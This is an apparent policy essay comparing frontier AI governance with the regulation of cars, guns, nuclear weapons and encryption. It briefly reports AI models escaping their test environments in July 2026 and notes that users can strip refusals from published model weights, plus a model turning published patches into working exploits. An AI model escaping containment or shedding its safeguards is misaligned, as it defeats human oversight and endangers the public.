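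If a car turns out to violate a standard or have a dangerous defect, the maker must tell the agency and the owners and repair it free of charge. Injured people can also sue. Since *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York case about a wooden wheel that collapsed, American courts have increasingly let victims sue the manufacturer directly, even if they bought the car from a dealer.

A system that relies on makers to report their own faults can fail badly. General Motors fitted some cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Its engineers knew of the problem for about a decade before the company began a recall in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. The company paid $900 million to settle a criminal case. The same could happen with frontier AI, because the developer usually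 knows far more about a model's faults than any regulator. But few people took the scandal as a reason to nationalise General Motors. The usual proposal was to make companies report defects sooner and to punish concealment more severely.

### The law of 1966

In the first half of the twentieth century, American road safety efforts focused mostly on drivers. States tested and fined them, and the car industry encouraged the view that careless people caused crashes. Researchers, several of them doctors, began to study what happened inside the car instead. They noticed that many of the injuries came from a "second collision", when the occupant hit the steering column or the windscreen, and that designers could make this collision survivable regardless of who caused the crash.

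The federal government had almost no power over car design. In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused the manufacturers of neglecting safety and opened with the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car he thought prone to losing control. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life. When this came out, a Senate subcommittee summoned the company's president, James Roche, who publicly apologised to Nader in March 1966. The affair made Nader famous and a law very hard to resist. The Senate passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act by 76 to 0, the House passed it by 371 to 0, and President Johnson signed it that September.

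The US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government set standards for every new car, and a companion law pushed the states to improve licensing, road design and emergency care. The first standards required seat belts, steering columns that collapse on impact and brakes with a back-up circuit.

In 1966 about 51,000 people died on American roads, or 5.5 for every 100 million vehicle miles. The 2025 rate was one-fifth as high. Americans now drive about 3.6 times as far, so at the 1966 rate about 183,000 people would have died in 2025.

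The Act accounts for only part of the decline. The rate had already fallen by about 80% between 1921 and 1961, before any federal design standards existed, as states introduced licences and built better roads. Interstate highways, which separate opposing traffic, spread after 1956. Campaigns and tougher laws reduced drunk driving from the 1980s, and ambulances and trauma surgery improved. Most Americans did not wear seat belts until states began to require it in 1984.

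Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. His total includes features that makers introduced before any standard required them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards saved no lives on balance because drivers in safer cars took more risks, but most later research has found that this behaviour cancels only part of the gain. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* is sceptical of the old regulatory approach but accepts that belts, bumpers and back-up cameras helped.

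Britain has fewer than half as many road deaths per mile as America, so the American rules fall well short of the best that private ownership allows. A defender of premise 2 can fairly reply that after sixty years of regulation, more than 36,000 Americans still die on the roads each year. Society tolerates that number for cars, but it would not tolerate a similar rate of failure in something that could kill millions at once.

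### Expected deaths

A count of past deaths measures the danger of a technology well only if the future will resemble the past. For rare disasters a better measure is expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. As an illustration, with numbers invented for the purpose, suppose that some event would kill one billion people and has a 0.1% chance of happening in any given year:

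0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 expected deaths a year

If a nuclear war would kill a billion people and had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, its expected toll would be a million deaths a year, about the same as that of cars. Counting past deaths would miss this risk, because in most years there would be no war and nobody would die. The chance of getting through 81 years without one is 0.999^81, or about 92%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore quite compatible with nuclear weapons having an expected toll as high as that of cars.

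The result depends heavily on the probability, which is the number people know least about:

| Yearly chance of an event that kills one billion people | Expected deaths a year | Compared with road deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | Nearly nine times as many |
| 0.1% | 1 million | Slightly fewer |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | Less than a tenth |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | Less than a hundredth |

Some people will think this method understates the danger, because it treats a billion deaths in one year as equal to a million deaths a year for a thousand years, although the sudden loss would also destroy the hospitals, governments and supply chains that survivors need. Others will think it can overstate the danger, because anyone can multiply a guessed probability by an enormous number and use the result to justify drastic action. Both objections are reasonable. The calculation is not enough to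 decide what a government should do, but it does show that a low death toll so far does not prove that the risk is low.

### Learning from crashes

Road deaths come from many small, mostly independent events, so their total is predictable and regulators can learn from them. The largest annual change in NHTSA's figures since 2014 is the 10.8% rise of 2021. NHTSA's census of fatal crashes covers every death within 30 days of a crash on a public road. If a type of car rolls over too often, the agency can find the pattern in the data, change a standard, and check later data to see whether the change worked. Thousands of people may die in the meantime, but the country survives and can correct the mistake.

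Daalder argues that some risks are too catastrophic and irreversible to leave to market competition, because a catastrophe might not allow a second try. His argument does not depend on how many people a technology kills in a normal year, so the death toll of cars does not refute it.

Even with cars, regulators are slow to act on what they learn. NHTSA first proposed requiring automatic protection such as airbags in 1969, but airbags became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 models. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the agency has just given carmakers two more years to fit automatic emergency braking, which it expects to prevent 362 deaths a year once fully in place. AI models, by contrast, took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei points out.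 A regulator that took thirty years to act on what it had learned would be writing rules for models that had long been out of use.

AI produces small accidents that regulators could study. Investigators got plenty of evidence from the models that escaped from their test environments in July 2026, and no deaths have been reported. Such incidents are useful warnings if large disasters have the same causes as small ones, but they would teach regulators less about a deliberate attack. Noahpinion notes that the world did not grasp how destructive an airliner could be until terrorists flew some into buildings in 2001, and warns that the first comparable attack with AI could already do enormous damage.

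Software also weakens the assumption that accidents are independent. In 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles with the same weakness. A flaw in shared software can in a single day affect every vehicle that runs it, whereas a bad driver endangers one stretch of road. Frontier models are more like the Jeep's software than like drivers, because millions of people use copies of the same few models.

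### Whether the monopoly kept the nuclear toll low

The death-count argument compares cars under private ownership with bombs under state ownership. The low toll from bombs that only states can own does not show what would happen if companies and private citizens could buy them. The toll may even be low because the weapons are controlled. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) credits the international community with preventing both the use and the spread of nuclear weapons.

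Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, argues that the evidence since 1945 suggests the spread of nuclear weapons does not lead to nuclear war. If he is right, the controls deserve less credit for the low death toll. But the weapons spread only from state to state, so we cannot tell from this history how many people private ownership would have killed. It would be reckless to treat the low toll as evidence that the monopoly was unnecessary.

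### What society gets in return

Cars, unlike warheads, are useful to almost everyone, which explains much of why the law treats the two so differently. Noahpinion argues that although anyone could drive a car into a crowd, controlling cars as strictly as guns would devastate the economy.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked his students whether they would accept a gift from an evil deity that would make life more pleasant in exchange for the lives of a thousand young people every year (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity*, 2010). Almost all of them refused. He then asked how the gift differed from the automobile, which at the time killed about 55,000 Americans a year. The students' answers suggest that people tolerate cars partly out of habit. Society never voted on whether cars were worth the deaths, which accumulated while people were already arranging their lives around driving.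 The treatment of cars is therefore a weaker precedent than the death-count argument assumes, because a practice that most people would reject if it were new cannot show what level of risk they would accept from AI.

AI nevertheless resembles cars in its expected benefits. Amodei expects it to speed up the development of new medicines, and Noahpinion expects large gains in productivity. AI may even reduce road deaths. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough", though Schneier remarks that the article sounds as if a driverless-car company had paid for it. Driverless cars are limited evidence against a government monopoly, however, because a system built to drive need not be a frontier model. A government could monopolise the most capable general-purpose models and leave driverless cars in private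 hands.

Large benefits are a reason to let the public use a technology, but not necessarily to let private companies own it. A government with a monopoly on frontier AI could sell access, much as the Atomic Energy Commission leased uranium to power companies. But the government would decide who could use the models and for what, and a researcher or business it turned away would have no other supplier, whereas car buyers who dislike one manufacturer can go to another.

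### A disputed probability

The argument from catastrophe assumes that an AI catastrophe is likely enough to worry about, and so far only forecasts support that. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to the seemingly precise figures in these forecasts. Its two writers, who spent years examining predictions of environmental collapse, want to see how disaster would happen and the assumptions behind each number. They think new risks usually turn out to look much like old ones, but they accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI.

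Forecasters disagree about AI risk by enough to change how it compares with cars. In 2022, before today's models existed, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, how likely AI was to kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert on AI risk answered 12% and the median superforecaster about 2%. If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years and the death toll is the minimum of 800 million, the experts' figure comes to roughly 1.2 million expected deaths a year, about the same as cars, and the superforecasters' to about 220,000, less than a fifth as many.

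Even if the probability of a catastrophe were agreed, a government deciding on a monopoly would need to know how much lower the risk would be if it owned the models than if it strictly regulated private developers. In the billion-death example, a monopoly that cut a yearly risk of 0.1% by only a tenth would prevent 100,000 expected deaths a year. If state control made a catastrophe more likely, expected deaths would rise. The institute's forecasters did not estimate the difference in risk between state ownership and strict regulation.

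## Guns: private ownership with a limit on heavy weapons

Guns are designed to injure or kill, whereas most road deaths are accidents, so gun law is a closer parallel than traffic law to how governments might handle the deliberate misuse of AI. The United States leaves most guns in private hands and applies stricter rules to heavier weapons. Some opponents of AI regulation go further, arguing that widespread gun ownership makes people safer and freer, and that widespread access to AI would do the same.

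### How American law grades weapons

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934, after gangland killings such as the St Valentine's Day Massacre. According to *National Firearms Act*, a short history by the ATF, the federal agency that enforces the law, Congress wanted to discourage or end the trade in the gangsters' weapons by taxing it. Owners of machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns had to register them, and anyone who made or transferred one had to pay a $200 tax, nearly $5,000 in today's money.

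In 1968 the Supreme Court made the Act almost unenforceable by ruling that the duty to register forced owners of illegal weapons to incriminate themselves. Congress fixed the problem that year in the Gun Control Act, which also added a category of "destructive devices". The definition in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code* covers bombs, grenades, mines and most weapons with a bore of more than half an inch. Under a 1986 law, civilians may keep and sell only machine guns lawfully owned before 19 May 1986, and newer ones are reserved for government agencies. The gun-control group Giffords points out that the same law loosened the rules for ordinary guns, partly by limiting how often ATF could inspect dealers.

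| Weapon | Federal rule for private owners |
|---|---|
| Ordinary handguns, rifles and shotguns | Licensed dealers must check the buyer's background; most private sellers need not |
| Silencers and short-barrelled guns | Owners must register them, though a court lifted this duty in some states in August 2026 |
| Machine guns | Owners may hold only registered guns from before May 1986, and pay $200 on each transfer |
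| Destructive devices | Owners must register each one and pay $200 |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Nobody may own them |

The grades reflect the history of crime as well as destructive power. For example, a civilian can still register a new grenade but not a new machine gun. Rifles of .50 calibre, with a bore of half an inch, are just within the limit. Giffords says that in nearly every state, any 18-year-old who passes a background check can buy one. The government allows some private possession of the ingredients of even the most destructive weapons. A private laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria for research if it registers and the FBI clears its staff.

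Part of this system lapsed in some states in 2026. Congress had cut the tax on silencers and short-barrelled guns to zero, and on 5 August a federal judge in Texas held, in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, that without a tax Congress had no constitutional basis for making people register them. The ruling took effect in more than a dozen states after the Justice Department let the deadline for an emergency appeal pass, according to OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026). Machine guns and destructive devices remain subject to the tax, as Halbrook (2026) notes in *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis*. Anyone drafting an AI licence might therefore base it on a power that a later budget can't remove.

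In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion limited the right to weapons in common use and let governments ban "dangerous and unusual" ones. Justice Stephen Breyer objected that this test was circular, because a weapon would gain protection if enough people bought it before Congress restricted it. A government that waits to restrict powerful AI will face the same problem in practice, because it will have to take models away from people who already use them.

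### Private tanks

US federal law lets Americans own a tank with a working main gun, contrary to Noah Smith's claim in Noahpinion, where he contrasts such tanks with guns to illustrate the limits on private weapons. An ATF spokesperson explains in Gander Newsroom's *Is it legal to own a tank in Michigan?* that a working cannon counts as a destructive device, so the owner needs registration, a tax stamp and background checks. The Daily Dot found a tank with a registered 120 mm gun and ten projectiles on sale for about a quarter of a million dollars. State or local law may still forbid ownership, and each explosive shell counts as a separate destructive device.

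Smith's mistake matters a little for his argument. He uses the tank to show that governments already keep the most powerful weapons to themselves. But Congress mostly chose licensing for heavy conventional weapons, which supporters of an AI monopoly consider too weak. The outright ban starts with weapons that could kill thousands, so his argument from gun law supports a state monopoly on AI only if frontier models should be classed with those weapons rather than with cannons.

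### Gun deaths in the United States and Japan

Guns killed 46,728 people in the United States in 2023, more than died on its roads that year. About 58% of the deaths were suicides and 38% were homicides. Provisional figures for 2024 were lower, at about 44,000.

Japan bans handguns for almost all civilians. Someone who wants a shotgun must attend a class, get a medical certificate, and pass a written exam, a shooting test and a police check of their record and home life. In 2018, Japan recorded nine gun deaths and the United States recorded 39,740, a rate per person more than a thousand times as high.

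Gun law can't explain the whole gap. Japan also has far fewer killings by other means, and its overall suicide rate is higher than America's. Its controls also failed to stop a man from killing the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a homemade gun in 2022. But Japan achieved these figures while allowing some private gun ownership, which counts against premise 2, at least for weapons that kill a few people at a time.

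### The claim that AI is like a gun

The argument for dispersing AI goes back to Orwell's October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, which proposed that expensive weapons favour despotism and cheap ones give ordinary people a chance. Orwell called tanks and bombers tyrannical weapons and muskets and rifles democratic ones, and credited the musket with making the American and French revolutions possible. The atom bomb worried him because only three or four countries could afford to make it. But his rule is about who holds power, and he did not think dispersal was safe. He wrote that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the police state or returned the world to barbarism.

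*Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025) applies the rule to language models. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, thought ChatGPT looked like a tank when it came out in 2022, because only a few rich companies could build a model like it. By 2025, cheaper and open models had given him some hope that language models would be more like muskets. Frontier AI has features of both, because training a model is very expensive but running a copy costs much less.

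Dean compares AI directly to guns in *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, a 2023 essay for American Thinker. He argues that nuclear safety depends on keeping the weapons with a few rational owners, because nobody can stop a strike once it begins. He thinks the best defence against an attacker with a gun, however, is another armed person, and that a state monopoly on guns leads to tyranny and a criminal one to plunder. AI is like guns, in his view, because one person's powerful model is dangerous if nobody else has one, much as a prosecutor is when the defendant has no lawyer. He therefore wants the public to have open models that rival those of large companies.

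Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave the idea far more weight in the summer of 2026. In July he argued in the Wall Street Journal that safety should rest on a balance of power, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He developed this in August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everybody had one, they would use it to repair their own systems. Meta has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it plans to sell or give such systems to billions of people.

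Zuckerberg departs from the gun argument by wanting the police and the armed forces to keep an advantage, through more computing power and, in some cases, more advanced models. He also wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems early. He is arguing for a strong state alongside an equipped public, which opposes a state monopoly but gives little support to the idea that armed citizens can do without the state.

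*AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, argues that dangerous technology should be decentralised and that its benefits will offset its harms. The Second Amendment gives that view only limited support, because under *Heller* it does not cover dangerous and unusual weapons. If frontier models became as destructive as their builders fear, gun law would be a reason to restrict them.

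### Whether more guns make people safer

The self-defence part of the argument can be tested. From the 1980s many American states passed right-to-carry laws, which require officials to give almost any adult who meets basic conditions a permit to carry a concealed gun. If armed citizens deter criminals, violent crime should have fallen in those states relative to the others. The economists John Lott and David Mustard reported in 1997 that it had, but a National Research Council panel found in 2004 that the evidence could not establish whether the laws reduced violent crime.

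John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber studied the question again in 2019 with more years of data and a method called synthetic control. For each state that adopted a law, they built a comparison from a mix of states without one, weighted to match the adopting state's crime record before the law. For Texas the mix was mostly California and Wisconsin. Averaged over 33 states, violent crime ten years after the law took effect was about 13 to 15% higher than in the comparison mix.

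The method can't rule out that something else changed in the adopting states at the same time, but the result fits the wider literature. RAND, a research institute that grades gun studies by quality, concluded in the 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* that the evidence supports a link between these laws and more gun homicides, though it found the evidence inconclusive for many other laws and outcomes. Later work by Donohue and colleagues found that thieves stole more guns and the police solved fewer crimes, which might explain why more carrying would backfire.

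Crime figures can't show whether private guns prevent tyranny. Japan and Britain have strict gun laws and free elections, while guns were common in Iraqi homes under Saddam Hussein, so private guns are neither necessary nor sufficient for political freedom. Scalia conceded in *Heller* that small arms might be useless against modern bombers and tanks. This suggests that courts and elections matter more than rifles, though it doesn't refute Orwell's worry about concentrated power. Courts and elections would also have to be the main restraints on a government with a monopoly on AI.

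### When defence keeps pace with attack

The studies weaken the gun analogy more than they weaken Zuckerberg's conclusion about AI. A gun protects its owner only by threatening or wounding someone else, whereas an AI model can find a weakness in software and repair it before anyone attacks. Whether it is safe to disperse AI depends on how well such defence works against each danger.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argue that growing investment by both sides may help attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *x*, independently of each other. Users install a share *p* of the repairs. The expected number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is:

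100 × *x* × (1 − *px*)

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if users install every repair | Usable flaws if they install 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

Zuckerberg's prediction matches the bottom of the middle column, where defenders find everything and users install every repair. The danger would increase before that point is reached, as David Wroe, a security analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warns in his reply to Zuckerberg's July article (Wroe (2026), in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*). A head start for defenders would help a lot. If they found 90% of the flaws while attackers found 50%, and users installed every repair, only five usable flaws would remain instead of 25. This supports Zuckerberg's plan for early government access, but it also supports delaying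 a model's public release while flaws are repaired, which he mostly resists.

The last column is closer to real life. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disabled more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. The attackers used a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost, so state possession had not kept it from criminals. AI may speed up patching, but even very capable models won't protect a hospital that can't switch off an old scanner to update it.

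Zuckerberg also expects many AI agents with different goals to keep one another in check. Platformer objects that he treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, even though people may be losing control of the systems themselves. A gun does not act on its own, so gun policy does not show how to handle this danger.

### Engineered disease

Biological attacks are much harder to defend against than cyberattacks. After one successful release, the defenders have to protect everyone. A software company can send a repair to a billion devices overnight, but protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but testing took most of the year. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine only in December, by which time covid had killed about 1.5 million people on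 official counts.

Smith's worst case is an angry teenager whose AI agent arranges for a laboratory to make a lethal virus and post it to him. Giving his neighbours equally capable agents would not protect them once the virus was spreading. Better ventilation, stocks of masks and faster vaccines would help, and so would checks by companies that make DNA to order. Most of these take years to build or need rules that bind every supplier, so private access to AI is a poor substitute for them.

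Zuckerberg accepts part of this. He wants governments to control the production of harmful materials, which he thinks will be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. He also notes that people have been able to make dangerous compounds for decades and have rarely caused a major disaster. That is fair evidence about the past, but attackers then needed scarce expertise that a model might now supply. He promises to change strategy if harmful cases appear, which would be reasonable for car defects, but the first case of a contagious disease could itself lead to catastrophe.

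Wroe sees the special treatment of biology as a sign that the balance-of-power strategy is unreliable for other threats too. This goes too far, because software can be repaired in ways that people can't. His stronger objection is to Zuckerberg's choice between access for everyone and control by a few. Wroe replies that elected governments can regulate access without owning the models or keeping them for themselves.

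A graded law of this kind would leave most models unrestricted and limit those that could help someone start an epidemic. It would be harder to write than gun law, because AI still lacks a dividing line like the one between reactor fuel and bomb material. A company that keeps its model's weights private can make the model refuse to explain how to culture a virus while still letting it repair a hospital's software. Once the company publishes the weights, users can remove the refusal, much as a small illegal part can turn a pistol into a machine gun. American law treats such a part as a machine gun in itself, but police can seize a piece of metal more easily than they can retrieve every copy of a file.

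## Encryption: a government attempt to control software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the United States listed it as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence from the State Department. In the 1990s ordinary software began to include encryption, and the government tried for most of the decade to keep strong encryption from leaving the country. It failed, even though it was attempting much less than a monopoly, since it never banned Americans from using strong encryption within the country.

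### Key lengths and export licences

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export software with certain 40-bit ciphers, which American intelligence agencies could break. Stronger products needed a licence that the State Department seldom gave for general sale. Netscape therefore made a 128-bit version of its web browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, cracked a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger computers.

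Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, spent about $250,000 on a machine that tested roughly 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long the machine would have needed to try every key.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^20 years |

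Regulators thus had an exact, measurable limit on what could be exported, which AI regulators lack. The limit helped them very little, because they could not stop people from copying the software.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away. Others posted it on the internet, and it was soon in use abroad. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993, on the theory that Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

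The export rules treated printed code differently from code on disk. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but not a disk containing the book's code. Zimmermann took advantage of this by publishing PGP's source code as a book in 1995. When a new version came out in 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned its printed code and rebuilt the program.

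The Clinton administration tried another approach in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed for telephones. The chip offered stronger encryption than the export rules allowed, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Using the chip was voluntary. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption but lock the police out by forging the data that identified the chip to them. Only a 16-bit checksum protected that data, and a computer could try all 65,536 possibilities. Few people wanted the chip anyway, since they could get strong encryption without a government key, and foreign buyers had no reason to choose a telephone that the US government could tap. The project had ended by 1996.

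### The Bernstein case and the retreat

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government told him to register as an arms dealer and apply for an export licence. He sued, and in April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed with him in 1999 by two votes to one, largely because officials could delay or refuse a licence without a deadline or court review. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but the Supreme Court has never decided how far the protection goes.

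The government had been loosening its controls since November 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998, and in January 2000 it allowed the export of retail software of any strength after a single technical review. Anyone could also post encryption source code online after notifying the government. Some controls remain, mainly on sales to embargoed countries.

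### Why the controls failed

A copy of PGP cost nothing to make and worked as well as the original, so a single leak was enough to spread it abroad. Programmers outside the United States could also write their own encryption, since the mathematics was published. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and banks and online shops needed strong encryption to take payments safely.

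The courts probably affected the timing more than the result. Even if Bernstein had lost, the foreign products would have stayed on sale and PGP in circulation. Nuclear secrets leaked too, but a bomb-maker with the design still needed fissile material, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary computer.

The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption in mass-market products, which may be all that some officials expected. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys allowed for export in the 1990s, because programmers had never removed that option.

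### Copying a trained model

Model weights are a file, and people can copy them as easily as they copied PGP. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive and takes a little over an hour to send over a one-gigabit connection. Running a model this large takes a server with several expensive chips, so a stolen copy is more useful to a company or a criminal group than to a teenager. But *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the most advanced models within a year or less.

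Anyone can already download models that are only months behind the best. Epoch's latest general estimate, based on an index that combines many tests, is that the leading open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, 2026). In October, Lee and Barry found a wider gap of six to seven months for cyber skills alone (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, 2026).

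The best open-weight models are also foreign. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. A US law against publishing weights would therefore remove only Ergo, the weaker model, much as the encryption rules restrained Netscape but not foreign programmers.

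Models a few months old can do real harm. Epoch's researchers gave the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, regards releasing the weights of such models as a persistent and irreversible risk. It also sees some value in the lag between closed and open models, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to prepare. A government could give them more time by delaying publication of the weights.

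Closed weights are easier to guard, since a few companies keep them on their own servers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control their export, announcing the AI Diffusion Rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule required export licences for chips worldwide and for the weights of certain closed models, identified partly by the computation used in training. It exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule, including the category for weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So nobody knows how well an export control on weights would work.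 The rule would have restrained companies that obey the law, but not spies or thieves.

Rivals can also learn from a model without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one, and it can collect those answers by paying for access like any other customer. Many observers think Chinese companies have relied heavily on distillation, though several of the companies deny it. Rivals could also distil a government monopoly's models if it sold access to the public.

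### Chips compared with enriched uranium

Zimmermann could write PGP at home, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, running for months. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. This supply chain is narrower than the one for enriched uranium, which more than a dozen countries have produced at some point.

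A large training site is also hard to hide. A cluster of 160,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip from 2022, needs roughly 220 megawatts including cooling and other equipment, about as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and the electricity company knows who pays for the power.

In other respects chips are a worse choke point. Private companies own most of them and trade them across borders. Nobody keeps a public register of them, so even national totals are estimates. For example, *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) cites figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that put China's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026. An inspector looking for a secret training site would have to find a few thousand chips among millions, most of them in legitimate use.

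### How the export controls have worked

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the limits, and a year later the government tightened the rules to catch them. It also extended the rules to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, which the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed was still in force in May 2026.

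The US government has since allowed the sale of some chips it had been withholding. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) places the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped sales of older chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. Over the next six months they approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. The approved chips were not necessarily delivered, and Beijing was discouraging purchases. Even so, a government using chips to enforce a monopoly could not make exceptions on this scale.

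Smugglers also supply China with chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but it opposes a bill that would require such checks.

Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries. These rentals supplied an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The rule of 19 November 2026 closed much of this loophole. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips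 Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts many US-owned buyers.

This extension may be open to a legal challenge. A company that sued could cite BIS's past advice that renting out computing power was not an export, and its earlier request that Congress pass a new law on the subject, both noted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

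The controls seem to be slowing Chinese developers. Several reportedly now take a year or more between releases, up from six months, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that their lag could grow to nine months. It is too early to attribute much of this to the November rule, partly because American companies have also made distillation harder. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, as the 1946 Act encouraged Britain to build its own bomb. Huawei now expects to finish its next AI chip in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule.

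### The falling cost of training

The uranium needed for a simple bomb depends on physics and has changed little since the 1940s, but the computation needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling as developers find better methods. The table uses Edwards and Emberson's data on training computation and on capability as measured by Epoch's index. The last column is a rough estimate of how many H100 chips could do the training in 90 days, running at about 40% of their top speed.

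| Model | Released | Training computation (operations) | Capability score | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 6,800 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | 160,000 |
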